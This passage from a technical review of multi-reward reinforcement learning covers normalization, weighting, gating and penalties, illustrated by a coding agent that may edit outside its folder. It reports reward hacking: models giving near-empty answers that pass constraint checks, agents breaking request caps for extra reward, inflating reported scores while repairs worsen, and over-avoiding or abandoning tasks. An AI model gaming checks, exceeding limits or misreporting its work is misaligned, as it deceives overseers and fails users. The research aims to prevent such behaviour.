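Leaving out the division also separates totals of 1 and 2 in the two-attempt example, but the model then never learned the format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The difference in scale can't explain the failure by itself, because the division doesn't change the balance between the two rewards within a group. A likely reason is that once all attempts at a prompt are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences in format, which otherwise stay small. The training curves in *SAW* fit this explanation, since with ordinary GRPO the format reward rose mainly after correctness had levelled off, around step 25 to 30.

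GDPO's lead is smaller or absent in other tests. For the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, Liu and colleagues report 40.87% accuracy with GDPO and 39.20% with GRPO. *SAW* tested both methods on a later version of the leaderboard, where GDPO scored higher than GRPO at 1.5 billion parameters (33.82% against 32.55%) and lower at 3 billion (35.58% against 36.27%). Olaleye and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion model with rewards that all lay between 0 and 1, which left less difference in scale to correct. With two rewards, the training reward was almost the same for both methods. With three, GDPO's training reward was higher (1.089 against 1.013), as was its accuracy on new prompts, though GRPO's accuracy varied widely between runs. With four, GDPO's training reward was again higher (1.257 against 1.116), but both methods scored about 0.52 on new prompts.

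### Noise, ties and priorities

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *SAW* illustrates this with four attempts whose scores on one reward are nearly perfect and differ only by random errors of about 0.05. Normalizing each reward separately turns these errors into ±1.41, almost as large as the real difference of 1.73 on the other reward, and the two best attempts swap places. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting mean squared error of GRPO's update. Other things being equal, this bound doubles when the variance of the reward on a prompt halves.

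With scores of 0 or 1 and groups of four, the standard deviation is either zero or at least 0.43, so the enlargement is modest, but it grows with group size. In a group of 64 with a single violation, that attempt gets a normalized intent score of −7.9. Such a strong penalty may be desirable if the violation is real, but an attempt that the checker flagged by mistake would be penalized just as strongly.

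Normalization provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group has the same score. If the agent always ranges freely, then in about 13% of groups all four attempts leave the folder, and the intent term is zero for each of them. Any success in such a group is reinforced as much as it would be by the task reward alone. GDPO's batch step also increases the weight of the groups whose scores differ. For a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the factor as the square root of the ratio of all groups to groups without a tie, so the advantages double if scores differ in only a quarter of the groups.

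Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't set a priority between them either. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when one objective is safety and the other is style. Weights can be added back, but Liu and colleagues found that they often fail to enforce a priority when one reward is much easier to earn, and suggest giving that reward only once the model has earned the harder one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) offers some support for this kind of gating. It describes four runs based on GDPO, none of which beat a single reward gated on correctness, and attributes this to dilution of the correctness signal. One of the runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so they provide little evidence about the method itself.

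Even on a common scale, a high task score can make up for a broken limit. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, replace the average of the normalized scores with a soft minimum:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-k z_j}\right)$$

*M* is the number of rewards, and a larger *k* gives the lowest score more weight. In the earlier group of four, with two successes and one outside edit, a plain average gives the outside edit −0.37 and the honest failure −0.21. The soft minimum at *k* = 1 gives them −1.10 and −0.49. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with the soft minimum and 0.207 with GDPO at their best checkpoints. At the end of training, it scored 0.217 with the soft minimum and 0.042 with GDPO. The two methods were about equally accurate on tool calling. The soft minimum gives the most weight to whichever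 normalized score is lowest, so it would enforce a minor style rule as strictly as the folder limit.

Correlated rewards change the effective weights further, because the variation they share enters the sum more than once. Olaleye and colleagues removed this overlap before adding the rewards. This raised training reward by 3.8% over GDPO with three rewards and 3.9% with four, but did not improve accuracy on new prompts. For two rewards with weights *a* and *b*, the correction makes the one with the smaller weight count negatively when their correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²). With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics test with nearly identical rewards, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A developer would have to rule out this sign change before using the method on a reward that enforces a limit.

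### Anchors and shifting weights

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, address small differences and ties in requests with several constraints, where the reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets. They sample the attempts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how varied the model's outputs are, so that fewer groups tie. They also score each attempt against a fixed anchor:

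$$\delta = 2\sqrt{C}\,(r - 0.5)$$

*C* is the number of constraints and *r* is the share met. A tanh function caps both the anchor score and the group-relative score, limiting positive values to 1.25 and negative values to −2. The final advantage is 20% anchor score and 80% group score. If the folder limit were the only constraint and all four attempts in a group broke it, the method would give each attempt an advantage of about −0.27, while GRPO would give each zero. This discourages the violations but doesn't show the model a better alternative.

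With groups of eight, Llama-3.2-3B met 71.3% of IFEval constraints when trained with the full method, compared with 66.1% under GRPO. The share of prompts on which it met every constraint, which matters more for firm limits, rose only from 58.5% to 59.8%, while the anchor without the other changes reached 62.5%. On the paper's own test set, the full method raised Gemma-2-2B's share of fully correct answers from 29.0% to 32.8%. Varying the temperature saved computation, since with groups of four it brought Gemma to 30.6%, slightly more than GRPO achieved with groups of eight.

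*SAW* gives less weight to rewards that the model has nearly mastered. It weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean. If a score is 0 or 1 and its average is *p*, the coefficient is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so rarely earned rewards get more weight.

For the coding agent, the weighting shifts toward whichever goal is met less often. If 80% of attempts succeed and 40% keep the limit, the weights are 0.58 for the task and 1.42 for intent, on a scale where equal weights are 1 each. If 10% succeed and 95% keep the limit, they are 1.86 and 0.14. The second case is risky because the limit loses most of its weight when hard tasks give the agent more reason to make outside edits, and the weight recovers only after violations have become more common. *SAW* lets the developer multiply in fixed priority weights, which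 would reduce this risk.

The measured gains from *SAW*'s weighting are small. On tool calling, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 36.27% to 36.35% at 3 billion. GDPO's accuracy rose from 33.82% to 34.02% and from 35.58% to 36.62% at the same sizes. On summaries scored out of 20, GRPO's score rose from 18.20 to 18.80 and GDPO's from 18.80 to 19.07. The method added less than 3% to training time, while the gradient-based weighting of Lu, Wang and colleagues added 159% to 189% in the same tests.

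### Mixing policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids combining the rewards during training. Its method, PRISM, uses a single language model in several roles, each selected by a short learned prefix. Each reward has its own positive role, trained on that reward alone, and a shared negative role is trained to produce attempts that do badly on any of the rewards. To choose the next token, PRISM adds up the positive roles' scores for each candidate, using adjustable weights, and subtracts a multiple of the negative role's score.

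The paper compares PRISM with GDPO and with GRPO on summed or multiplied rewards, using two science tests. The overall score averages correct format, accuracy and the share of answers with both. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 62.73 with PRISM and 44.96 with the best alternative, mostly because it learned the answer format far better. On GPQA, the harder test, 81.25% of its answers were in the correct format with PRISM, against at most 27.68% with the alternatives, while accuracy was 33.04% against 30.80%. For Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led by only 69.31 to 68.71 overall. The paper reports 71.34 against 63.30 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of PRISM's averages doesn't match its components. Recalculating it like the others lowers PRISM's overall score to 65.9 and its lead from 8.0 points to 2.6. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 53.46% with PRISM and 52.13% with GDPO.

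The trade-off between success and violations remains. PRISM's derivation starts from a weighted sum of the rewards, minus penalties for failing badly on any one of them and for moving away from a reference model. If every role reached its optimum, the mixture would be the best policy for that combined objective. The practical difference is that an operator can choose the weights after training. In a tool-calling test with three positive roles, giving one a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 produced the best result on that role's own measure. An operator could adjust how careful the coding agent is about the folder in the same way, which is convenient for a preference but a weakness for a firm prohibition. The roles also use extra memory and computation whenever the model runs, since two rewards require three roles for every token.

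## When the model earns the easiest part of the reward

Normalization can balance two scores only in groups where the attempts differ on both. Early in training, all the attempts at a hard task often fail, while only some stay within the limits. The intent term then supplies most of the usable signal, so the model improves on it first. This can be harmless. In one of Li and Shi's tests, a small model rarely solved the tasks with or without a penalty for harmful actions, but the penalty cut those actions to about a sixth. It becomes a problem when the easiest way to stay within the limits also makes success less likely.

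This can happen to the coding agent on hard tasks. If it starts out using Stay inside, Range freely and Stop a third of the time each, 11% of its attempts succeed and 78% keep to the limit. With groups of four attempts, 62% of groups include both attempts that keep to the limit and attempts that break it, but only 38% include both successes and failures. If training then moves the agent to using Stop 90% of the time and the other two strategies 5% each, its success rate falls to 1.7%. Only about 7% of groups then contain a success to reinforce, so the agent has little chance to relearn the task.

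A simplified model shows how lopsided the early updates can be. Suppose one adjustable number sets the odds of keeping the limit and another, independent of it, sets the odds of success. GRPO's average update to each number is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{w\,p(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

Here *p* is the current rate of compliance or success, *w* is the weight on that score, and σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. If the model keeps to the limit half the time and succeeds 2% of the time, equal weights make the update towards compliance 13 times as large as the one towards success. The imbalance disappears once compliance reaches 98%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then the same for both. The success rate can catch up from there, but only if the model is still attempting the task.

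A reward can dominate training even when most of its variation is noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice among 50 options, using three rewards that tracked the options' values with different amounts of noise. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

### Keeping the limits by doing little

Constraints on written answers give clear examples, because a program can check them without judging whether the answer is any good. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on requests with constraints such as required keywords, and based the reward only on whether the answers met the constraints. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score on IFBench, their test of unfamiliar constraints, rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5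 to 21.3. In one example of over-training, the answer to a word problem about flower prices repeats the required keywords again and again.

To counter this, if an answer had earned some reward for constraints, they added 1 when a separate model rated it highly and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30. Those scores come from step 1,100, so longer training might have made up some of the difference.

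Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tracked the same kind of collapse during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the constraint data from Pyatkin and colleagues, with a reward of 1 if the answer met every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. By step 180, the model was earning the full reward and its median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 the median was 18. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times, the model answered "China" and earned the full reward.

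For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on their own data, LIFT-Train, where the task is to write a document on a given topic. Programs check some constraints, such as the language of a section, and a language model judges whether the text covers the required content. The median answer length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. The table gives scores out of 100 at step 180.

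| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench (checkable constraints) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (constraints and content) | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF (expert-written criteria) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (mixed criteria) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

IFTrain raised the IFBench score by 16 points, while the AdvancedIF score fell by 1.8. The differences on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small, so the model's answers are better evidence of the collapse than these two scores. LIFT-Train avoided the collapse, but its gains hardly carried over to other tests.

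Apart from content scoring, the two runs differ in topics and prompt format, and a request for a document invites a longer answer than an ordinary question does. LIFT-Train also gives partial credit for each constraint, whereas the IFTrain reward was all or nothing. Goldstein and colleagues ran a control on LIFT tasks without outlines, since these look more like IFTrain prompts, and answers stayed a healthy length there too. The outline is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in length, but the topics or the partial credit still could.

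The content check was also lenient. The judge accepted 45 of the 78 answers that human annotators rejected. On tasks without outlines, Goldstein and colleagues' formula would give an answer without meaningful content roughly half the reward if it met all the checkable constraints, although they expect such an answer to score close to zero. A lenient content score may therefore be enough to prevent collapse, as long as a real answer scores clearly higher than an empty one.

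Agents can show the same pattern by avoiding anything a limit might cover. In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents playing the cooking game Overcooked received an added reward for following instructions and learned to avoid the tomato and one of the cutting boards even when no instruction applied. The task required both, so they never completed it. The paper's own method, MAVIC, separates the value of following instructions from the value of the task. In a box-pushing game, its agents followed 99% of instructions and earned 288 points when none applied, compared with 290 for agents trained without instructions.

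### Passing the check by ignoring the limits

The task reward can also be the easier part, especially when breaking a limit makes success more likely. Even without this conflict, a model may learn only what the task reward measures. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training on correct math answers improved reasoning but not instruction following. Adding a reward of 0.1 for using the right reasoning markers helped slightly in some models and made almost no difference in others.

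Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which the agent can always finish within the rules but earns more by breaking them. In one, the agent completes computing jobs with help from an outside service and may send it only a limited number of requests. Requests beyond the limit still work and produce useful output. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, once on the task reward alone and once with 1 subtracted from the reward for any attempt that broke a rule.

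| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule under the tight cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without breaking a rule, tight cap | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work completed, tight cap (out of 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work completed, higher cap (out of 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so they would all have received the same task reward if it had been 1 or 0 for that goal. The incentive to break the cap came from the reward for extra work. Training on the task alone also made the agent do more work when it had permission for more requests. It became both more capable and less compliant, and a developer who looked only at the work would see an improvement.

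A model can learn to break rules for reward even when most of its training data contains no such conflicts. When conflicts made up a quarter of the data, 18.8% of attempts under the tight cap broke a rule and earned more than any compliant strategy could, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on conflicts alone. With further training on the mixed data, the share rose to 97.9% after 128 updates.

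In another of Shen's tasks, the agent repairs software and the reward depends on the reports it publishes. Training on that reward pushed the reported score close to its maximum while the repairs got worse. Shen tested a small model in environments designed so that violations would increase the reward. The results therefore show that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

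### Why lowering the weight may change little

If a model optimizes one part of the reward too heavily, a natural response is to lower that part's weight. Liu and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They first weighted the two rewards equally. Under both GRPO and GDPO, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

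They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version with lower weights on length, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The table shows results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

| Length weight | Too long, GRPO | Correct, GRPO | Too long, GDPO | Correct, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 54.4% |
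| 0.5 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 54.7% |

Halving the weight changed the share of overlong answers by only 0.2 points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO, though accuracy rose by 1.9 and 0.7 points. With a weight of 0.25, the model exceeded the length limit noticeably more often, but it still kept to the limit on at least 95% of the problems.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty. The weight on the easier reward has to fall far enough to offset how much faster the model can earn it. In the simplified model above, where the early updates favour compliance by 13 to 1, halving the weight on compliance still leaves a ratio of more than 6 to 1. The weight would have to drop to about 0.08 to balance the two rewards.

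GRPO's normalization can also cancel the weight completely, as it did for the lone success in the group of four. If the attempts in a group are all wrong or all correct, only the length score varies, and the advantages are the same at a weight of 0.5 as at 1. GDPO's batch step undoes much of the weight reduction if the attempts within most groups differ only in length score.

The small loss of accuracy from the length limit probably matters as well. With GRPO at equal weights, the share of overlong answers on AIME fell by 83.5 points while accuracy fell by 5.2. When the weighted rewards are added, these changes raise the total at any length weight above about 0.06, and all four weights in the test were well above that. This is a rough estimate, because AIME was not the training data and training cut answers off at 8,000 tokens. But it suggests that the model could have kept its answers short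 at all four weights even if both rewards had been equally easy to learn. A developer who puts accuracy first needs a different rule, such as giving the length reward only for correct answers.

### Rewarding answers that still fit the request

A content judge can make empty answers less profitable, but it adds another model to training. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, look for a cheaper signal. They start from the probability of an answer *y*, given a request *x* and its constraints *k*, and split it with Bayes' rule:

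$$\log p(y \mid x,k) \;=\; \log p(k \mid x,y) \;+\; \log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \log p(k \mid x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The first term on the right reflects whether the answer meets the constraints, which the checking program measures. The middle term reflects how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request alone, and a reward for constraints leaves it out. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appears more than five times. A model trained only on constraints replied "config", which meets the constraint but would be a very unlikely reply to someone who had asked only what the function does.

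Simply adding a reward for likelihood creates a different problem, because repetitive text is easy to predict and therefore scores well. Yoon and colleagues' method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards a range of likelihoods instead. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. The training program then measures how likely each answer is as a reply to the request alone, using the average log-probability per token. This gives a lower bound ℓ₀ from the constrained answer and an upper bound ℓ₁ from the unconstrained one. If *v* is the share of constraints that a new attempt meets and ℓ is its likelihood, the reward is

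$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An attempt that meets no constraints gets no reward. An unlikely answer keeps its reward for the constraints but misses the bonus, so the method still allows unusual answers when a constraint requires them. An answer above the upper bound loses its entire reward, which discourages repetition. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, the program gives no bonus.

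The table shows what each part contributes for Qwen3-1.7B. The second column is the model's IFBench score. GPT-5.6 Sol rated answer quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints plus direct likelihood reward | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
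| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across five model setups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training on constraints alone raised the average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93 but cut quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF achieved about 43% of that IFBench gain, reaching 34.64, while quality stayed essentially level at 4.59. On three other tests with broader criteria, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while training on constraints alone did so on 14.

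Some of the gain that CALIF gave up was of little use to a requester. On prompts where the original model failed the constraints and the trained model met them, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the constraint reward and 0.28 with CALIF. Yoon and colleagues also tried strengthening GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference copy. A penalty strong enough to restore Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98 left its IFBench score at 23.0, barely above where it started.

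CALIF improved constraint satisfaction without lowering quality at every bonus size tested, from 0.001 to 1. This may be because GRPO's normalization enlarges even a tiny bonus when all the attempts in a group meet the same number of constraints. Tülu 3 scored slightly higher on quality when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge than with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but lower on IFBench (26.89 against 29.78). CALIF needs at most one extra pass through the reference copy for each attempt, which takes much less compute than running such a judge.

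The method assumes that the original model already answers the request well. This assumption is reasonable for explanations and short essays, but less so for a hard bug fix. The original model could be likely to make a forbidden edit when asked to fix the bug, and a plausible repair can still fail the tests. CALIF would need a separate task reward for such tasks.

### Detecting it during training

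A total reward can rise while its most important part gets worse. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B stayed within the length limit on 8.5% of AIME answers and was correct on 29.8%, for an average total of 0.38. After GRPO training with equal weights, it stayed within the limit on 89.2% and was correct on 23.1%, for a total of 1.12. A plot of the total alone would show the score nearly tripling but not the drop in accuracy. For the coding agent, a developer should plot success, compliance and the share of attempts that achieve both. It is also useful to plot the share of groups in which each score varies, because this shows when the task reward has stopped providing a signal.

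Average scores can still hide empty answers, so it helps to count them directly. Goldstein and colleagues counted answers of fewer than 30 words that scored at least 0.8. With IFTrain, these made up 28.5% of answers at step 180 and 38% at step 390, compared with none for LIFT-Train. The equivalent for a coding agent is an attempt that stays within every limit but changes no code.

Shorter answers alone don't prove that a model has collapsed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, reports that answers became shorter during instruction training while scores rose by 14.0 points on IFBench and 17.4 on AdvancedIF. Someone has to read a sample to tell concise answers from empty ones. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes such a check on held-out requests. It compared answers from before and after training, looking for ones that met the criteria in words but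 lacked substance, and found no systematic decline in quality.

Held-out requests are most useful when the test also scores something the reward left out. IFBench uses constraints the model hasn't practised but checks them the same way the training reward does, so its score could rise by 16 points during the collapse. Tests that score content, such as AdvancedIF, are better suited to finding the problem.

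For agents, a developer can also repeat the same task with different permissions. Shen did this to check whether the penalty had merely taught the agent to make fewer requests. When the cap on requests was higher, the agent trained with the penalty used the extra allowance without breaking a rule in 93.8% of attempts, up from 68.8% before training. It had learned to respond to the permission, unlike the Overcooked agents that avoided the tomato whether or not an instruction applied.

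*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) shows why a good compliance rate is not enough to establish that an agent is following commands. All sixteen commands in the training system met their target of 80% success or came within five percentage points of it, but a command could reach its target without changing what the agent did. For example, the program issued the attack command only once the agent had an army, when the criterion for success was already easy to meet. The researchers exposed the problem by freezing the trained agent, changing only the command, and measuring whether its army moved differently.

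## Paying for success only when the limits are kept

With additive weighting, an agent can earn the intent score without doing the task, and the task score without keeping the limits. A gate prevents this by making one reward depend on another score. The strictest version sets the reward to the product of the two scores, *u*·*c*. If both scores are 0 or 1, an attempt earns 1 if it succeeds within the limits and 0 otherwise.

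Some agent training already works this way. *SpeechGym* (2026), a system for training voice agents, takes its reward unchanged from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The reward multiplies the scores for up to five conditions, such as whether the final database is correct and whether the agent told the customer everything required, so failing any one makes the reward 0.

The formula *u*·*c* is symmetric in the two scores, so neither takes priority unless it also adds reward on its own. For example, *u* + *w*·*u*·*c* rewards every success and adds a bonus of *w* if the successful attempt also kept the limits. In this reverse order, adherence adds reward only when the attempt succeeds. The table shows the average rewards for the coding agent, with a weight of 2 in the second row.

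| Reward | Stay inside | Range freely | Stop | Stay inside, hard | Range freely, hard | Stop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*·*c* | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *u* + 2·*u*·*c* | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.40 | 0 |

Stop earns nothing in either row, so the agent no longer gains by handing back hard tasks. On ordinary tasks, Stay inside earns the most under the gate, which has no weight to tune, and under the reverse order when the weight is above 1.33. On hard tasks, Range freely earns the most under both. No weight in the reverse order can change this, because Range freely has more successes both within the limits and outside them.

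The gate fails on hard tasks because an agent that breaks the limit gives up only its chance of a clean success, which is already small. Stay inside produces a clean success in 47.5% of attempts on ordinary tasks but only 3.8% on hard ones, so a stuck agent loses almost nothing by leaving the folder. It gains nothing from the forbidden edit either. Range freely has a small lead on hard tasks because 40% of its attempts happen to stay inside, and one in eight of those succeeds.

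Suppose three attempts in a group fail inside the folder and the fourth succeeds with an outside edit. Under the gate, all four earn 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. In the reverse order, only the fourth attempt earns a reward, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 whatever the weight.

### Adherence as a bonus for success

The reverse order suits preferences that matter less than the task. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on the length reward did little to protect accuracy in mathematics, so they gave that reward only if the answer was also correct. The table shows the results on AIME for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with equal weights on the two rewards.

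| Length reward | Correct, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, the condition raised accuracy above its starting level, which none of the four unconditioned weights had done. The best of those weights, 0.25, gave 54.7% accuracy and 3.9% overlong answers. Compared with that, the condition raised accuracy by 3 points and overlong answers by 8.4 points. With GRPO, the condition increased violations far more and left accuracy below its starting level.

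Violations rose most where the model was most likely to fail. On MATH, an easier test with about 94% of answers correct, GDPO's share of overlong answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. This fits the example, since a wrong answer loses no length reward by being too long. The condition also made the weight more useful, because lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

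Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, apply the same order to software agents, and count rewards for individual steps only if the long-term reward reaches a threshold. The book *What Broke & Why* describes a failure in a search agent that such a rule can prevent. The agent was first trained with a reward for correct answers alone, then with one that added answer accuracy to four behaviour scores, including whether retrieved text supported the answer and how many searches the agent made. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward was about 0.50. The remedy was to multiply the behaviour scores by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows with accuracy. A comparison run without this factor avoided collapse but performed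 worse.

However, three of the four behaviour scores were penalties, and the factor also removed these when the answer was wrong, so the agent received no extra penalty for repeated searches or malformed tool calls. This is tolerable for efficiency penalties but not for penalties on forbidden actions. For web agents, the book recommends applying safety penalties whether or not the task succeeds.

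### A penalty that applies to failures too

Under that advice, the coding agent's reward is *u*·*c* − *p*(1 − *c*), where *p* is the penalty for each violation. On hard tasks, Stay inside now averages 0.038 − 0.05*p* and Range freely averages 0.05 − 0.6*p*. Stay inside scores higher than Range freely when *p* is above about 0.022, and Stop scores higher than Stay inside when *p* is above 0.76. On ordinary tasks, Stay inside is best at any penalty below 9.5.

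Penalties from 0.022 to 0.76 work, a much wider range than the 0.545 to 0.8 for additive weighting. If Stay inside solved only 2% of the hard tasks, additive weighting would have no workable value, but penalties between about 0.06 and 0.38 would still make Stay inside the best strategy on both kinds of task. The penalty can be small because a forbidden success already earns no reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues repaired their over-trained model with a quality adjustment that has the same structure. It adds 1 to the reward for a good answer and subtracts 0.5 for a poor one, but only if the answer earned some reward for its constraints. With a single constraint worth 1, a good compliant answer earns 2, a poor compliant answer earns 0.5 and any other answer earns 0. If a good answer counts as a success, these rewards are equivalent to the gate with a penalty of 1/3, because GRPO's normalization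 removes differences of scale and constant offsets.

When a prompt has several constraints, the rule is looser, because an answer needs to meet only one of them to be eligible for the bonus. If each constraint is worth 1, a good answer that meets one gets a reward of 2, while a poor answer that meets two gets 1.5. This may partly explain why general answer quality recovered while the IFBench score stayed well below its level after training on constraints alone.

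A developer can also penalize attempts that fail some other condition. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives −0.5 to any attempt that runs out of tokens and scores only completed attempts against its safety criteria. It also subtracts 0.6 from a completed attempt with no reasoning, because a model might otherwise learn to skip reasoning to get a safe score.

### Groups in which nothing passes

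The gate's other drawback is that most attempts at a hard task earn the same reward of zero. A model that freely exceeds the limit on hard tasks succeeds 30% of the time, so 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, of its groups of eight attempts contain a success. It succeeds within the limit only 5% of the time, so only 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of the groups contain a success that kept the limit. The other 66% contribute nothing to training. The training program would need groups of 56 to raise the 34% to 94%.

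The more limits there are, the less often a model keeps all of them. If it keeps each of ten independent limits 90% of the time, it keeps all ten in 35% of attempts. With 20 limits, this falls to 12%, and with 40, to 1.5%. In tests by Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, the untrained model met every constraint on fewer than 10% of the prompts that had four constraints.

A curriculum addresses this by starting with tasks the model can already complete within the limits. On ordinary tasks, Range freely has a clean success in 90% of groups of eight, and the gate clearly favours Stay inside. An agent that learned to stay inside on these tasks would probably carry the habit over to hard ones. But the gate gives it no reason to keep it, so a curriculum works better with a small penalty for violations. *What Broke & Why* also suggests training first on examples of successful attempts.

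With partial credit, more attempts receive different rewards. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* has 10 to 40 criteria per task and rewards the share of criteria met to get a denser signal. *Rufus-Air*, whose checkable requests have two to six constraints, gives a positive reward only for meeting all of them.

Denser rewards don't always train better models. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards based on expert-style criteria, using the test it introduced. Rewarding only complete success gave an overall score of 58.1, rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mixture gave 55.7. The paper suggests that the strict reward keeps the model working to meet every criterion, which is also what the test measures.

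*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) helps explain when each choice works. In its experiments, models trained on requests with two constraints received either partial credit of 0.5 for each constraint they met or a strict reward only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, whereas the strict reward could lead it to learn both. In other cases with unequal difficulty, models learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed with the strict reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

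A developer can compromise by gating only the most important requirements. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted criteria but sets the total to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) also gives zero for failing an essential criterion, and caps the separate score for general quality when the criteria score is below 0.5. The folder limit would be essential for the coding agent, while a preference for short comments could stay in the sum.

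Training can also count a failed attempt as a success at a different request. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) removes from the instruction the constraints that an answer missed, then gives the answer a reward of 1 under the new wording. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels robot attempts in a similar way. If a robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put the tape there instead, the attempt counts as a success at putting the tape in the bowl.

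Removing a limit from the request is riskier when the limit is a prohibition. Removing the folder limit would teach the coding agent that it may edit files outside the folder when nobody forbids it. That might be true, but the same lesson would be wrong for deleting backups, which the agent should avoid even when the request doesn't mention them.

### Making every violation count against the agent

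Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, a paper on creative writing, set the penalty separately for each group so that every violation gets a negative advantage. A reward model scores the quality of each text, and a second model checks whether it meets all the constraints. The training program then subtracts a penalty δ from each text that breaks one:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

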